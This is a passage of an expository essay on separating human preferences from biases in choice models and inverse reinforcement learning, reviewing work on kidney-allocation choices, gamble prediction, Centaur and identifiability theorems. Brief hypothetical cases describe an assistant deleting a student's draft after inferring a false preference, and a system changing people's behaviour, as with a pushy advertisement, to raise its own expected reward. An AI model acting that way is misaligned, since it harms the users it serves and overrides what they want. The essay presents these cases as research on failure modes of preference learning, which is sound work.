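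DeepHalo is less informative about what people want. If every phone in a shop gains the same amount of utility, the choice probabilities stay the same. Choices can therefore show that the decoy helped B relative to A, but not whether it raised B or lowered A. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that the separate context terms can be identified only with extra constraints, so the model's "intrinsic" utilities depend partly on which constraints the modeller picks. Seshadri and colleagues proved that choices from sets of a single size can never identify the parameters of their pairwise model.

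CRCS avoids some of this ambiguity by assuming that B has the same utility in both shops and that the decoy changes only the evidence. An adviser can then use that utility, whereas a statistical model doesn't determine whether the shopper's choice with or without the decoy is the better guide to what they want.

### Editing each feature before adding them up

People also simplify options even when they can see all the details. In interviews about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, some people said they considered whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. A model that gives every extra dependant the same weight cannot represent this rule. A large neural network might learn the rule, but it would be hard to find inside the network.

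In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) propose a two-stage model. An editing rule first turns each feature into a score, and an aggregation rule then combines the scores into a choice. The editing rule might ignore a feature, apply a threshold or give each extra unit less weight than the one before.

They derive this structure from five axioms about H(x, y), the probability of choosing patient x over patient y.

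- Complementarity: the order in which the patients appear does not matter, so H(x, y) and H(y, x) add up to 1.
- Weak transitivity: the probabilities for x against y and for y against z are enough to calculate the probability for x against z, using a continuous function.
- Codomain span: for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another possible patient against whom the first would win with exactly that probability.
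- Noninteractive compositionality: if we know how changing one feature affects the choice and how changing another affects it, we can calculate the effect of changing both.
- Conditionally interactive compositionality: the previous axiom holds for all features except a chosen set of "context" features, which may alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that every patient has an overall score h, and that

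H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y))

where σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. With the logistic curve, for example, if x beats y 73% of the time and y beats z 73% of the time, then x beats z 88% of the time.

The fourth axiom divides the score among the features. Imagine turning x into y by changing one feature at a time. Each change moves the score by some amount, and the axiom ensures that the amounts add up regardless of the other features. The overall score is therefore a sum:

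h(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

Each term is the editing rule for one of the d features. If the fifth axiom replaces the fourth, the model has a separate set of editing rules for each value of the context features.

Logistic regression makes the stronger assumptions that σ is the logistic curve and that every editing rule is a straight line, so each extra unit of a feature counts equally. Replacing the logistic curve with a Gaussian one gives probit regression. In their tests, Cousins and colleagues replaced the straight lines with monotonic rules, which may flatten or jump but never change direction.

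Cousins and colleagues emphasise that their axioms are weaker than the classical ones, and that weak transitivity does not by itself assume a single latent utility. But the first three axioms together imply a single score for each patient, so the model is noisy rationality with a more flexible utility function. They extend the model to three or more patients using Luce's axiom, which rules out the context effects in the phone example.

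The axioms also exclude some of the heuristics that motivated the model, such as tallying, which means counting how many features favour each patient. Suppose three patients would gain 3, 2 and 1 decades of life, have waited 1, 3 and 2 years, and have 2, 1 and 3 dependants. Tallying ranks the first patient above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, each time by two features to one, and no set of overall scores can reproduce that cycle.

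### The kidney-allocation tests

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on existing data from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants. On each of ten days, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. The researchers removed repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks, which left about 383 answers per participant in the first study and 330 in the second. They then fitted a separate model to 70% of each participant's answers and tested it on the other 30%.

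They also simulated 1,000 choices for each of five deciders who used rules from the interviews. One decider, for example, gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependants and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years. Random noise then affected the final choice.

| Model | Study One, 15 people | Study Two, 40 people | Simulated deciders |
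|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was as accurate as logistic regression in the first study and one point more accurate in the second. Accuracy varied by five or six points between participants, so one point is a very small gain. The model was four points more accurate on simulated deciders, which shows that it can represent thresholds and similar rules when people use them. On the real data, the case for the model depends on whether its editing rules explain how people decide.

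Cousins and colleagues illustrate this with a participant they call P4. In the model fitted to P4's choices, dependants and alcoholic drinks per day mattered most, while past crimes hardly mattered. A patient's first dependant made a large difference, but a second made little. The number of years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants.

Logistic regression showed which features mattered most to P4 but missed both the threshold and the interaction. A decision tree found those two patterns but predicted only 70% of P4's choices correctly. Logistic regression predicted 76%, and even the two-stage model predicted only 78%.

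The threshold is uncertain because patients in the study had only 0, 1 or 2 dependants. A rule based only on whether a patient has any dependants is therefore hard to distinguish from a belief that the second dependant matters far less than the first. The model's process fidelity, meaning how closely it follows the steps by which P4 decided, depends on which is true. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust the fitted models.

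### Whether an adviser should follow the model

Computational rationality gives an adviser a clear reason to follow the latent utility. The shopper wants the phone with the highest utility and fails to choose it only because of imprecise perception. A program that can compare the phones exactly should therefore recommend the same phone with or without the decoy.

That reason depends on the utility function having the right form. In all four human datasets, De Peuter and colleagues assumed that utility was a weighted sum of an option's attributes. A shopper may buy the middle phone because they dislike extremes or want a choice they can defend to their family. Being in the middle is then part of the phone's appeal, but the model has no term for it and would have to attribute the choice to perception or to a taste for certain attributes. An adviser that relied on the model might talk the shopper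 out of a phone they had good reason to buy.

The two-stage model does not separate preference from simplification. P4 may believe that anyone with dependants deserves equal priority, however many they have, in which case the threshold is a moral view and an adviser acting for P4 should apply it. Or P4 may have ignored the exact number to get through 60 comparisons a day, and might be unhappy to see a hospital do the same. The editing rule is the same in both cases, but if two patients differ only in that one has one dependant and the other has two, they should tie under the first interpretation, while the second probably favours the patient with two.

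Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe an ideal process, the one a person would prefer to follow without internal or external constraints. They note that people's actual decisions sometimes violate those axioms, and ask whether an AI system built this way would match the process people use or an idealised version of it. But the model learns its editing rules from choices people made under those constraints. If P4 ignored the second dependant out of haste, the model would learn that omission as part of the ideal process.

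## How much of the correction to assume and how much to learn from data

Hybrid preference models differ in how much the modeller decides in advance. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker took their loss-aversion coefficient from an earlier study and applied it to everyone. Cousins and colleagues specified only that each feature of a patient has an editing rule, and let each participant's answers determine its shape. The least restrictive approach trains a neural network to predict which option people choose in each situation, without specifying any bias.

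A correction specified in advance works with very little data but may not suit the people it is applied to. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) fitted a version of prospect theory to students' choices between gambles in Israel. The best loss-aversion coefficient was 1.14, about half the figure of 2.25 borrowed from earlier work.

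Learning the correction avoids that kind of mistake but needs far more data. It also makes it harder to tell preference from bias in the learned model.

### Learning how someone plans

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can happen when a learner assumes the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant relying on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

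Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever method the person uses to turn goals into actions, and trained a neural network to imitate the planner. Since some planner can reconcile any reward with any behaviour, they had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That still isn't enough, because someone who always walks to the cafe might like it and plan well, or hate it and plan as badly as possible. They therefore tried two further assumptions separately:

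- The learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the others.
- The person plans nearly optimally. The learner first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 maps in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. A move sometimes slipped sideways instead of going in the chosen direction. One demonstrator was optimal, and the other five each had one bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence about where a move would lead, or underconfidence about it. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

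Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. The table shows their results averaged over the demonstrators.

| How the learner models the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
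| Network trained to imitate a noisily rational planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Among the networks, learning the planner was the safer choice. It roughly matched the better of the two fixed assumptions in each column, so it did not require knowing in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy.

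Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because of the last row. A network only approximates planning, so it loses accuracy. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned networks earned between 86% and 89%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

That conclusion depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner earned only 8.7% when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made noisy choices, and averaged over all twelve demonstrators it did worse than either learned network. It did well with most of the noiseless biased demonstrators, earning 96% for the naive discounter even though it had no term for discounting. Most of these demonstrators evidently still revealed enough about where the best reward was, so a learned bias had little to correct.

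This early result reflects the planning networks of 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce the loss. But data would remain a problem. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each specifying what the demonstrator would do in every square of a map, and no real person will supply anything like that.

Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning biases flexibly and assuming known human biases. Some later models do this, such as Kim and colleagues' model, in which foresight varies with the situation.

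### Giving a behavioural model to a learning algorithm

Research on choices between gambles has had much more human data to work with. The behavioural model behind much of it is BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Ido Erev and his colleagues published in 2017. BEAST does not distort amounts or probabilities as prospect theory does. It assumes that people combine a sense of each gamble's average payoff with a few outcomes that they imagine. Someone chooses gamble A over gamble B when

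(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the best estimate of a gamble's expected payoff, ST is the average of the imagined outcomes, and e is random error. People imagine outcomes using four "sampling tools". One draws outcomes with their true probabilities, and another draws them with equal probabilities. A third reduces each payoff to its sign (gain or loss), and the fourth picks the worst outcome.

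Suppose A pays $5 for certain, and B pays $60 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing. B's expected payoff is $6, so B leads by $1 on the best estimate. A person who imagines B's worst outcome and then draws one outcome with the true probabilities will probably imagine getting nothing both times. A then leads by $5 on the imagined outcomes and by $4 overall. Another person might treat B's outcomes as equally likely and imagine $60 once and nothing once. B's imagined average is then $30, so B leads by $25 on the imagined outcomes and by $26 overall. BEAST predicts the share of people who choose A from how often the imagined samples put A ahead overall.

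A hybrid called Psychological Forest turns BEAST into inputs for a machine-learning algorithm. Of its 31 inputs, 14 describe the problem itself. Another 16 are what Plonsky and colleagues call behavioural insights, quantities that psychology or common sense suggests should matter. One is the chance that A pays more than B minus the chance that B pays more than A, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the example. The last input, a behavioural "foresight", is BEAST's prediction of how many people will choose each gamble.

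BEAST-GB feeds the same information to gradient boosting, an algorithm that builds small decision trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm can therefore learn when BEAST is wrong and by how much.

BEAST-GB won CPC18, a choice prediction competition held in 2018. The full dataset contains 694,500 decisions by 926 people on 270 pairs of gambles. People chose 25 times between the two gambles in each pair they were given, and saw the results from the sixth choice onwards. Competitors could train their models on 210 of the pairs and had to predict average choices on the other 60, which the organisers published only after the deadline.

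The organisers expressed accuracy as an equivalent number of observations. A score of 20 means that you would need to observe about 20 people's choices before their average predicted the next person's choices better than the model does. BEAST-GB scored 23.7. The runner-up, a behavioural model based on BEAST with no machine learning, scored 22.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth with 15.2. With this amount of data, theory contributed much more than learning. BEAST-GB's predictions also had a correlation of 0.963 with those of BEAST, so the algorithm mostly made small adjustments.

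Accuracy fell when Plonsky and colleagues removed either the insights or BEAST's prediction from the inputs. The choice of theory also mattered. On 48 test problems without feedback or hidden probabilities, BEAST alone scored 15.2, while a version of prospect theory with random error scored 7.2. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) found that the comparison depends on how the problems are chosen. Prospect theory did very well on problems that researchers had systematically designed by hand, while BEAST matched or beat it on randomly selected problems when predicting new people.

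All these results concern the average choice of a group. In a second track of CPC18, competitors had to predict the choices of individuals. They knew how each of 30 people had chosen in 25 problems, and had to predict that person's choices in five more that other people had already faced. None of the 12 entries did better than assuming that each person would choose as the average person did. Learning what one user wants is closer to this second task than to predicting a group's average choice.

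Plonsky and colleagues later reported that BEAST-GB outperforms deep learning models on large datasets and predicts well across experimental contexts, so the theory is evidently still useful when there is more data.

*BEAST-Net*, by Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, rewrites BEAST as a function whose parameters a neural network can learn from data. This keeps BEAST's basic logic, whereas BEAST-GB can depart from BEAST's predictions wherever the data contradict them.

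### Starting a network from a theory

The five researchers who built BEAST-GB also tried using BEAST to train a network before it saw any human choices. Neural networks usually need large datasets, and the competitions offered only a few hundred problems. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Generate about 100,000 new pairs of gambles and use BEAST to predict how often people would choose each one.
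2. Train a network to reproduce those predictions.
3. Continue training on real human choices, with changes small enough that the network does not forget what it learned from BEAST.

The result is called a cognitive model prior. BEAST determines where the network starts, but training doesn't require the network to stay close to it, so the theory's influence can fade as human data accumulate. The method set new records on the data from both competitions, using only the description of each problem and none of the handmade inputs that BEAST-GB uses.

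Bourgin and colleagues also collected a much larger dataset online, later called choices13k, with more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems. Even with that much data, starting from BEAST reduced errors and made training more efficient. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extends the approach to gambles described in words. Its model is trained first on 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST.

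A network also learns the peculiarities of the experiment its data came from. One network that started from BEAST and was then trained on laboratory choices had a mean squared error of 0.0053 on test problems from the laboratory, but 0.0277 on those from choices13k, which was collected online. The online participants' choices were split closer to 50–50, even when one gamble was better in every respect. In those problems, mostly between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with between 62% and 97% online.

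Extra noise explains much of the gap. If 28% of online participants guess, and the rest choose like the laboratory participants but with their log-odds multiplied by 0.62, a 95% preference in the laboratory becomes a 76% preference online. Adding this adjustment to the laboratory network closed more than half the gap between its error on choices13k and the error of networks trained on choices13k.

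A noisily rational learner with β fixed at 1 would infer a utility difference of 2.9 from the 95% and 1.2 from the 76%. This would imply that the online participants cared less than half as much about getting the better gamble, when they may just have been less attentive. A network trained on choices13k would predict the 76% correctly without indicating that inattention might explain it.

### Searching for theories with constrained networks

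In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Joshua Peterson and his colleagues used choices13k to search for a theory of choice. They trained a series of networks, each under a theoretical constraint. The most restricted network had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility function. Others could also learn how people weight probabilities, as in prospect theory. The researchers then relaxed the constraints until the network's evaluation of each part of a gamble could depend on everything else on offer.

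The advantage of this approach is that each constraint is a psychological claim. If removing one improves predictions on new problems, people probably violate it. The least constrained network predicted best, which suggests that how much people value an outcome depends on the alternatives, as it did for the phones.

An unconstrained network is hard to interpret, so Peterson and his colleagues also built a simpler model to approximate it. When one gamble is better in every respect, this model predicts that people choose it with a fixed probability, which is learned from data. For other pairs, it averages two models in the style of prospect theory, using weights that a network sets for each problem.

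That model is much easier to interpret, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a latent utility, because it contains two value functions and moves between them as the gambles change. The fit to the data doesn't show whether one function represents what the person wants and the other a distortion, or whether both roughly approximate something else, so an adviser would have to decide.

Researchers have since applied the same strategy to two-player games. On more than 90,000 decisions from over 2,400 games, a neural network predicted people's opening moves better than the leading theories. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* then constrains the network to make it interpretable, and concludes that people's ability to respond well and to reason about the other player depends on the game's complexity. The constraints help separate a player's skill from the difficulty of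 the game, but the payoffs are known in advance, so the network doesn't have to learn what the players want.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, takes the learned approach furthest. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and many other tasks. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the participant's earlier choices.

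Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants left out of its training better than the original language model did. It also beat specialised cognitive models in nearly every experiment where the researchers compared them. It still predicted well when they changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. A single model that covers so many tasks is new. BEAST, for example, can't predict behaviour in a memory experiment.

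Critics have questioned whether Centaur works at all like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it recalled as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding later changed the instructions in several tasks. When they removed the task description, Centaur still predicted some of the choices better than the cognitive models did. When they told it to choose a particular option regardless of the question, in some tasks it still tended to give the answers people had given under the original instructions.

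Both criticisms concern whether Centaur reaches its answers the way people do. A participant's earlier choices strongly predict the next one, so a model can predict well by continuing the pattern without representing the task. The digit test is less damaging to the claim that Centaur predicts choices, because a model can predict answers in familiar experiments without sharing human limits. But it would matter a great deal to anyone using Centaur to work out which of a person's choices were due to poor memory.

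### Good predictions with the wrong preferences

Shah and colleagues show unusually directly that a model can predict actions well and still be wrong about what someone wants. Besides measuring the quality of the inferred reward, they moved the walls on each map, kept the true rewards in place, and measured how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator.

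| Learner | Actions predicted on the new maps | True reward earned by pursuing the inferred one |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no initial assumption of good planning | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network that starts as a near-optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The methods rank in opposite order in the two columns. The network with no initial assumption predicted best, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. It could adjust the planner and the reward together in any way that reproduced the actions, and nothing pushed it towards the correct split between them. Unlike the network's 2.6%, the exact planner's low prediction score is partly an artefact, because several actions are often equally good and the planner gets no credit for choosing a different one from the demonstrator.

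The larger models share this limitation. BEAST measures every outcome in money and takes a gamble's expected payoff as the best estimate of its worth, so it has no way to represent a taste for a smaller but certain payoff. BEAST-GB inherits this limitation, and its decision trees correct BEAST's forecasts without showing whether a correction reflects a taste or a mistake by the person. Whatever Centaur has learned about people's wants, habits and mistakes is spread across the same weights.

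Centaur's training transcripts mostly record people deciding under ordinary conditions. A designer who tried to extract preferences by using Centaur to predict what a participant would choose after more thought, or with a better memory, would therefore be extrapolating from little evidence.

Even if a successor to Centaur could predict perfectly when the smoker will light up and when they will leave the cigarettes at home, an assistant would still need a reason to side with the decision to leave them.

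## Whether behaviour alone can separate preferences from biases

Suppose a program could predict everything the smoker would do, even in situations that never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the program still could not infer what the smoker wants from this behaviour. Their argument is about identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one latent utility.

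They describe a person as a pair of a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner specifies what the person would do given any reward function, so it contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. In the smoker example, the planner adds 3.2 to the pull of any cigarette within reach and then applies the noisy-rationality rule. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, so every pair that produces this behaviour is a possible explanation.

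### One choice and three explanations

Someone at a drinks machine takes tea instead of coffee. At least three pairs explain the choice.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest reward |
| Hates tea and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing and just acts | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

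If the person wants tea, an assistant should bring tea. If they hate tea but choose what they dislike, it should bring coffee, and if they have no preference, either will do.

More observations do not help, because the same three explanations fit any record of behaviour. To explain the record as the person choosing well, we give a reward of 1 to whatever they do in each situation and 0 to everything else. If they take coffee on Tuesday, then coffee on Tuesday has a reward of 1. Reversing both the rewards and the planner gives the perverse explanation. The third explanation uses a planner that reproduces the record whatever the rewards are, so it fits every reward function, and behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out.

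Other kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves the person's ranking of options unchanged. If someone is known to choose optimally, watching them in enough different situations can resolve ambiguity that a few situations leave. But no new situation can separate the three explanations of the tea drinker's behaviour. This is why Shah and colleagues' network could predict actions well and still infer an almost useless reward.

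An assistant that cannot rule out any reward function cannot limit its losses very well. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, serving the wrong drink can reduce the person's reward by up to 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1 in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

The ambiguity is more dangerous when a system can change what people do. Suppose a pushy advertisement reliably makes a shopper buy a watch. The shopper may be rational and want the watch after seeing the advertisement, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want, and both explanations fit everything the shopper does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that changing someone's behaviour can increase a system's expected reward even if the system assigns a low probability to the rational explanation, as long as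 the new apparent goal is easy enough to satisfy.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. This preference seems like it should rule out contrived explanations such as the perverse tea drinker. Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple an object is by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

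Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes 100 bits. Any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour must then take at least 999,900 bits, since otherwise the pair and the instruction would make a shorter program. If each of the three crude explanations adds 100 bits to the description of the behaviour, each takes 1,000,100 bits and is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits.

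A sensible explanation would match human judgements about what the smoker wants, which of the smoker's actions are mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. The behaviour does not contain the information about mistakes, so the explanation has to add it. Suppose the sensible explanation takes 1,005,000 bits in total, 4,900 more than each crude one. Under a standard simplicity prior, every extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so each crude explanation starts out 2^4,900 times as probable as the sensible one. Since all of them fit the data perfectly, no observation will change that ratio.

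Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to specify how much it changed each person's offer and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

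Even if the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is no more complex than the crude ones, simplicity does not pick it out, because the crude ones are also close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and reward adds only a few bits, so simplicity also cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing signs, have short programs. Defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem.

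This is a gap in the proof, but it does not avoid the conclusion, because the designer of the special language would have to know the sensible pair already and would be building the missing assumption into the language. Hybrid models similarly exclude the crude explanations by assumption. Evans and colleagues' program never infers that Alice hates the cafe and plans perversely, because they gave it no planner of that kind.

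Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour, combined with a general preference for simple explanations, does not determine what that person wants. This does not rule out learning preferences from behaviour, but the learner also needs some assumption about the person's preferences or rationality that the behaviour does not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few minimal ones will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data. Their result does not show how strong the assumptions must be.

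### What a correct bias model leaves open

Even an observer who knows the planner exactly may be unable to identify the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied this for people whose impatience makes them change their minds. In their main example, the reward is −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits one step later, and 0 for going home. A reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t).

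Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A naive person therefore joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and does not join. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who joins and exercises as planned.

Suppose the observer knows that the person is naive and noisily rational with β = 1. This person joins 73% of the time, and exercises 27% of the time after joining. But someone who gets 1 from joining, loses 1 by exercising and gets no later benefit would join and exercise at the same rates, because in both cases joining looks 1 better than going home and exercising looks 1 worse.

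The two people need different advice. Without discounting, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 to the person who benefits from exercise. The other person gets 1 from joining and going home, and exercising would reduce this to 0.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They compare the discount function a person uses with another that gives a different weight to the next step. In nearly every environment where each episode must end, any reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but has different best plans under the second. This is a serious obstacle for an adviser who regards impatience as a bias, because the adviser needs to know what the person would do without it.

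The theorem covers unlimited data from a single environment, so data from other environments may provide the missing information. For example, an observer could offer both people the benefits of exercise without the exercise, and only one would want it.

### What a wrong bias model can do

In practice, the assumed planner will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which errors still let a learner infer a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour cannot tolerate any error in that assumption.

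A learner that assumes noisy rationality will identify the best behaviour as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. The smoker does not meet this condition because they smoke on 90% of occasions even though abstaining is better for them. For the inferred reward to rank every other course of action correctly too, the learner's model of the person can be wrong only about the rationality parameter β.

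All the standard models get preferences wrong if they assume the wrong discount rate or are wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose someone values a concert at 11 and a film at 10, but gives tomorrow's pleasures only 0.8 of their full weight. They choose a film tonight over a concert tomorrow, because tomorrow's concert is worth only 8.8 to them now. A learner that assumes no discounting will infer that they prefer films, and will choose the film for them even when both are on tonight.

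In these results, an inferred reward counts as a failure unless the best behaviour under it, or its ranking of behaviour, is exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong discount rate to do only slight harm. Their paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how much harm a misspecified model does.

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing the shop's other pack. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

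Freedman and colleagues also simulated people finding routes across small maps. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst of the options the learner assumed they had, so the learner shifted towards the opposite of the true reward. Other errors made no difference on average, because harmful and helpful errors cancel out when the person would choose the same route from either set of options and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one.

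### How much a small error costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by how far it diverges from the person's real behaviour. For each situation, they took the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person takes. This average is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

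Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. It shows that for any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

They illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter near 0 means that the person likes low numbers, and one near 1 means that the person likes high numbers. The person in this example likes low numbers but hugely overvalues a tiny range around 1. The range is so narrow that the person rarely picks from it, so their behaviour is close to noisily rational. But if the learner sees only one choice and that choice is 1, it will conclude that the person likes high numbers.

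Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe. Their second theorem rules them out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters vary, with a curvature of at least c. Each action then points towards one region of parameter values, with no second peak elsewhere. Under this assumption,

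expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The expectation is over the data sets the person might produce, and the divergence is an average over the situations they reach. If c is 2 and the average divergence is 0.04, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Reducing the divergence to 0.01 halves that limit to 0.1, so a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter bound on the error in the inferred reward.

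The guarantee can still be too weak to be useful, as it is for the smoker. If the learner knows only that the utility difference between abstaining and smoking is between −3 and 3, c is about 0.002. The divergence between the smoker's behaviour and the model without craving is 0.89, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 880, even though no two values in the range have a squared difference above 36. The actual squared error is 3.2², or about 10. If the learner included a craving but set its strength at 3 instead of 3.2, its estimate of the utility difference would be wrong by only 0.2.

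Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, moving up on a small map is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low θ or a high one, and an average of the two would be wrong.

The researchers tested how the errors grow in practice. On three small maps with lava, a nearby prize and a more valuable distant goal, they simulated people who underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. The learner assumed noisy rationality and had to infer the value of the distant goal. The researchers also simulated players landing a spacecraft in a video game, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's location. Some players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to play. In all these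 tests, small divergences between assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of player models, ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation of the human players. As the models became more human, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately.

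This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to match. Someone modelling a real person's preferences would not know which changes were improvements. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward once the learner has the right model of the person. It therefore limits the error that an imperfect assumption can cause, but does not address Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which concerns where the assumption comes from.

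### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

A bias can make preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random error, optimism and short-sightedness. In each of 20 small random problems, a learning algorithm used up to 30 steps of a person's behaviour to assign probabilities to 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm had an exact model of how each person departed from rationality. For seven of the eight kinds, at some strength of the departure, it identified the reward better than it did from the behaviour of a perfectly rational person.

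A bias can make behaviour depend more on what a person wants. Suppose a distant prize is worth 4 and a nearby prize is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person goes to the distant prize in both cases. A short-sighted person goes to the nearby prize if it is worth anything, so an observer can infer its value from their route.

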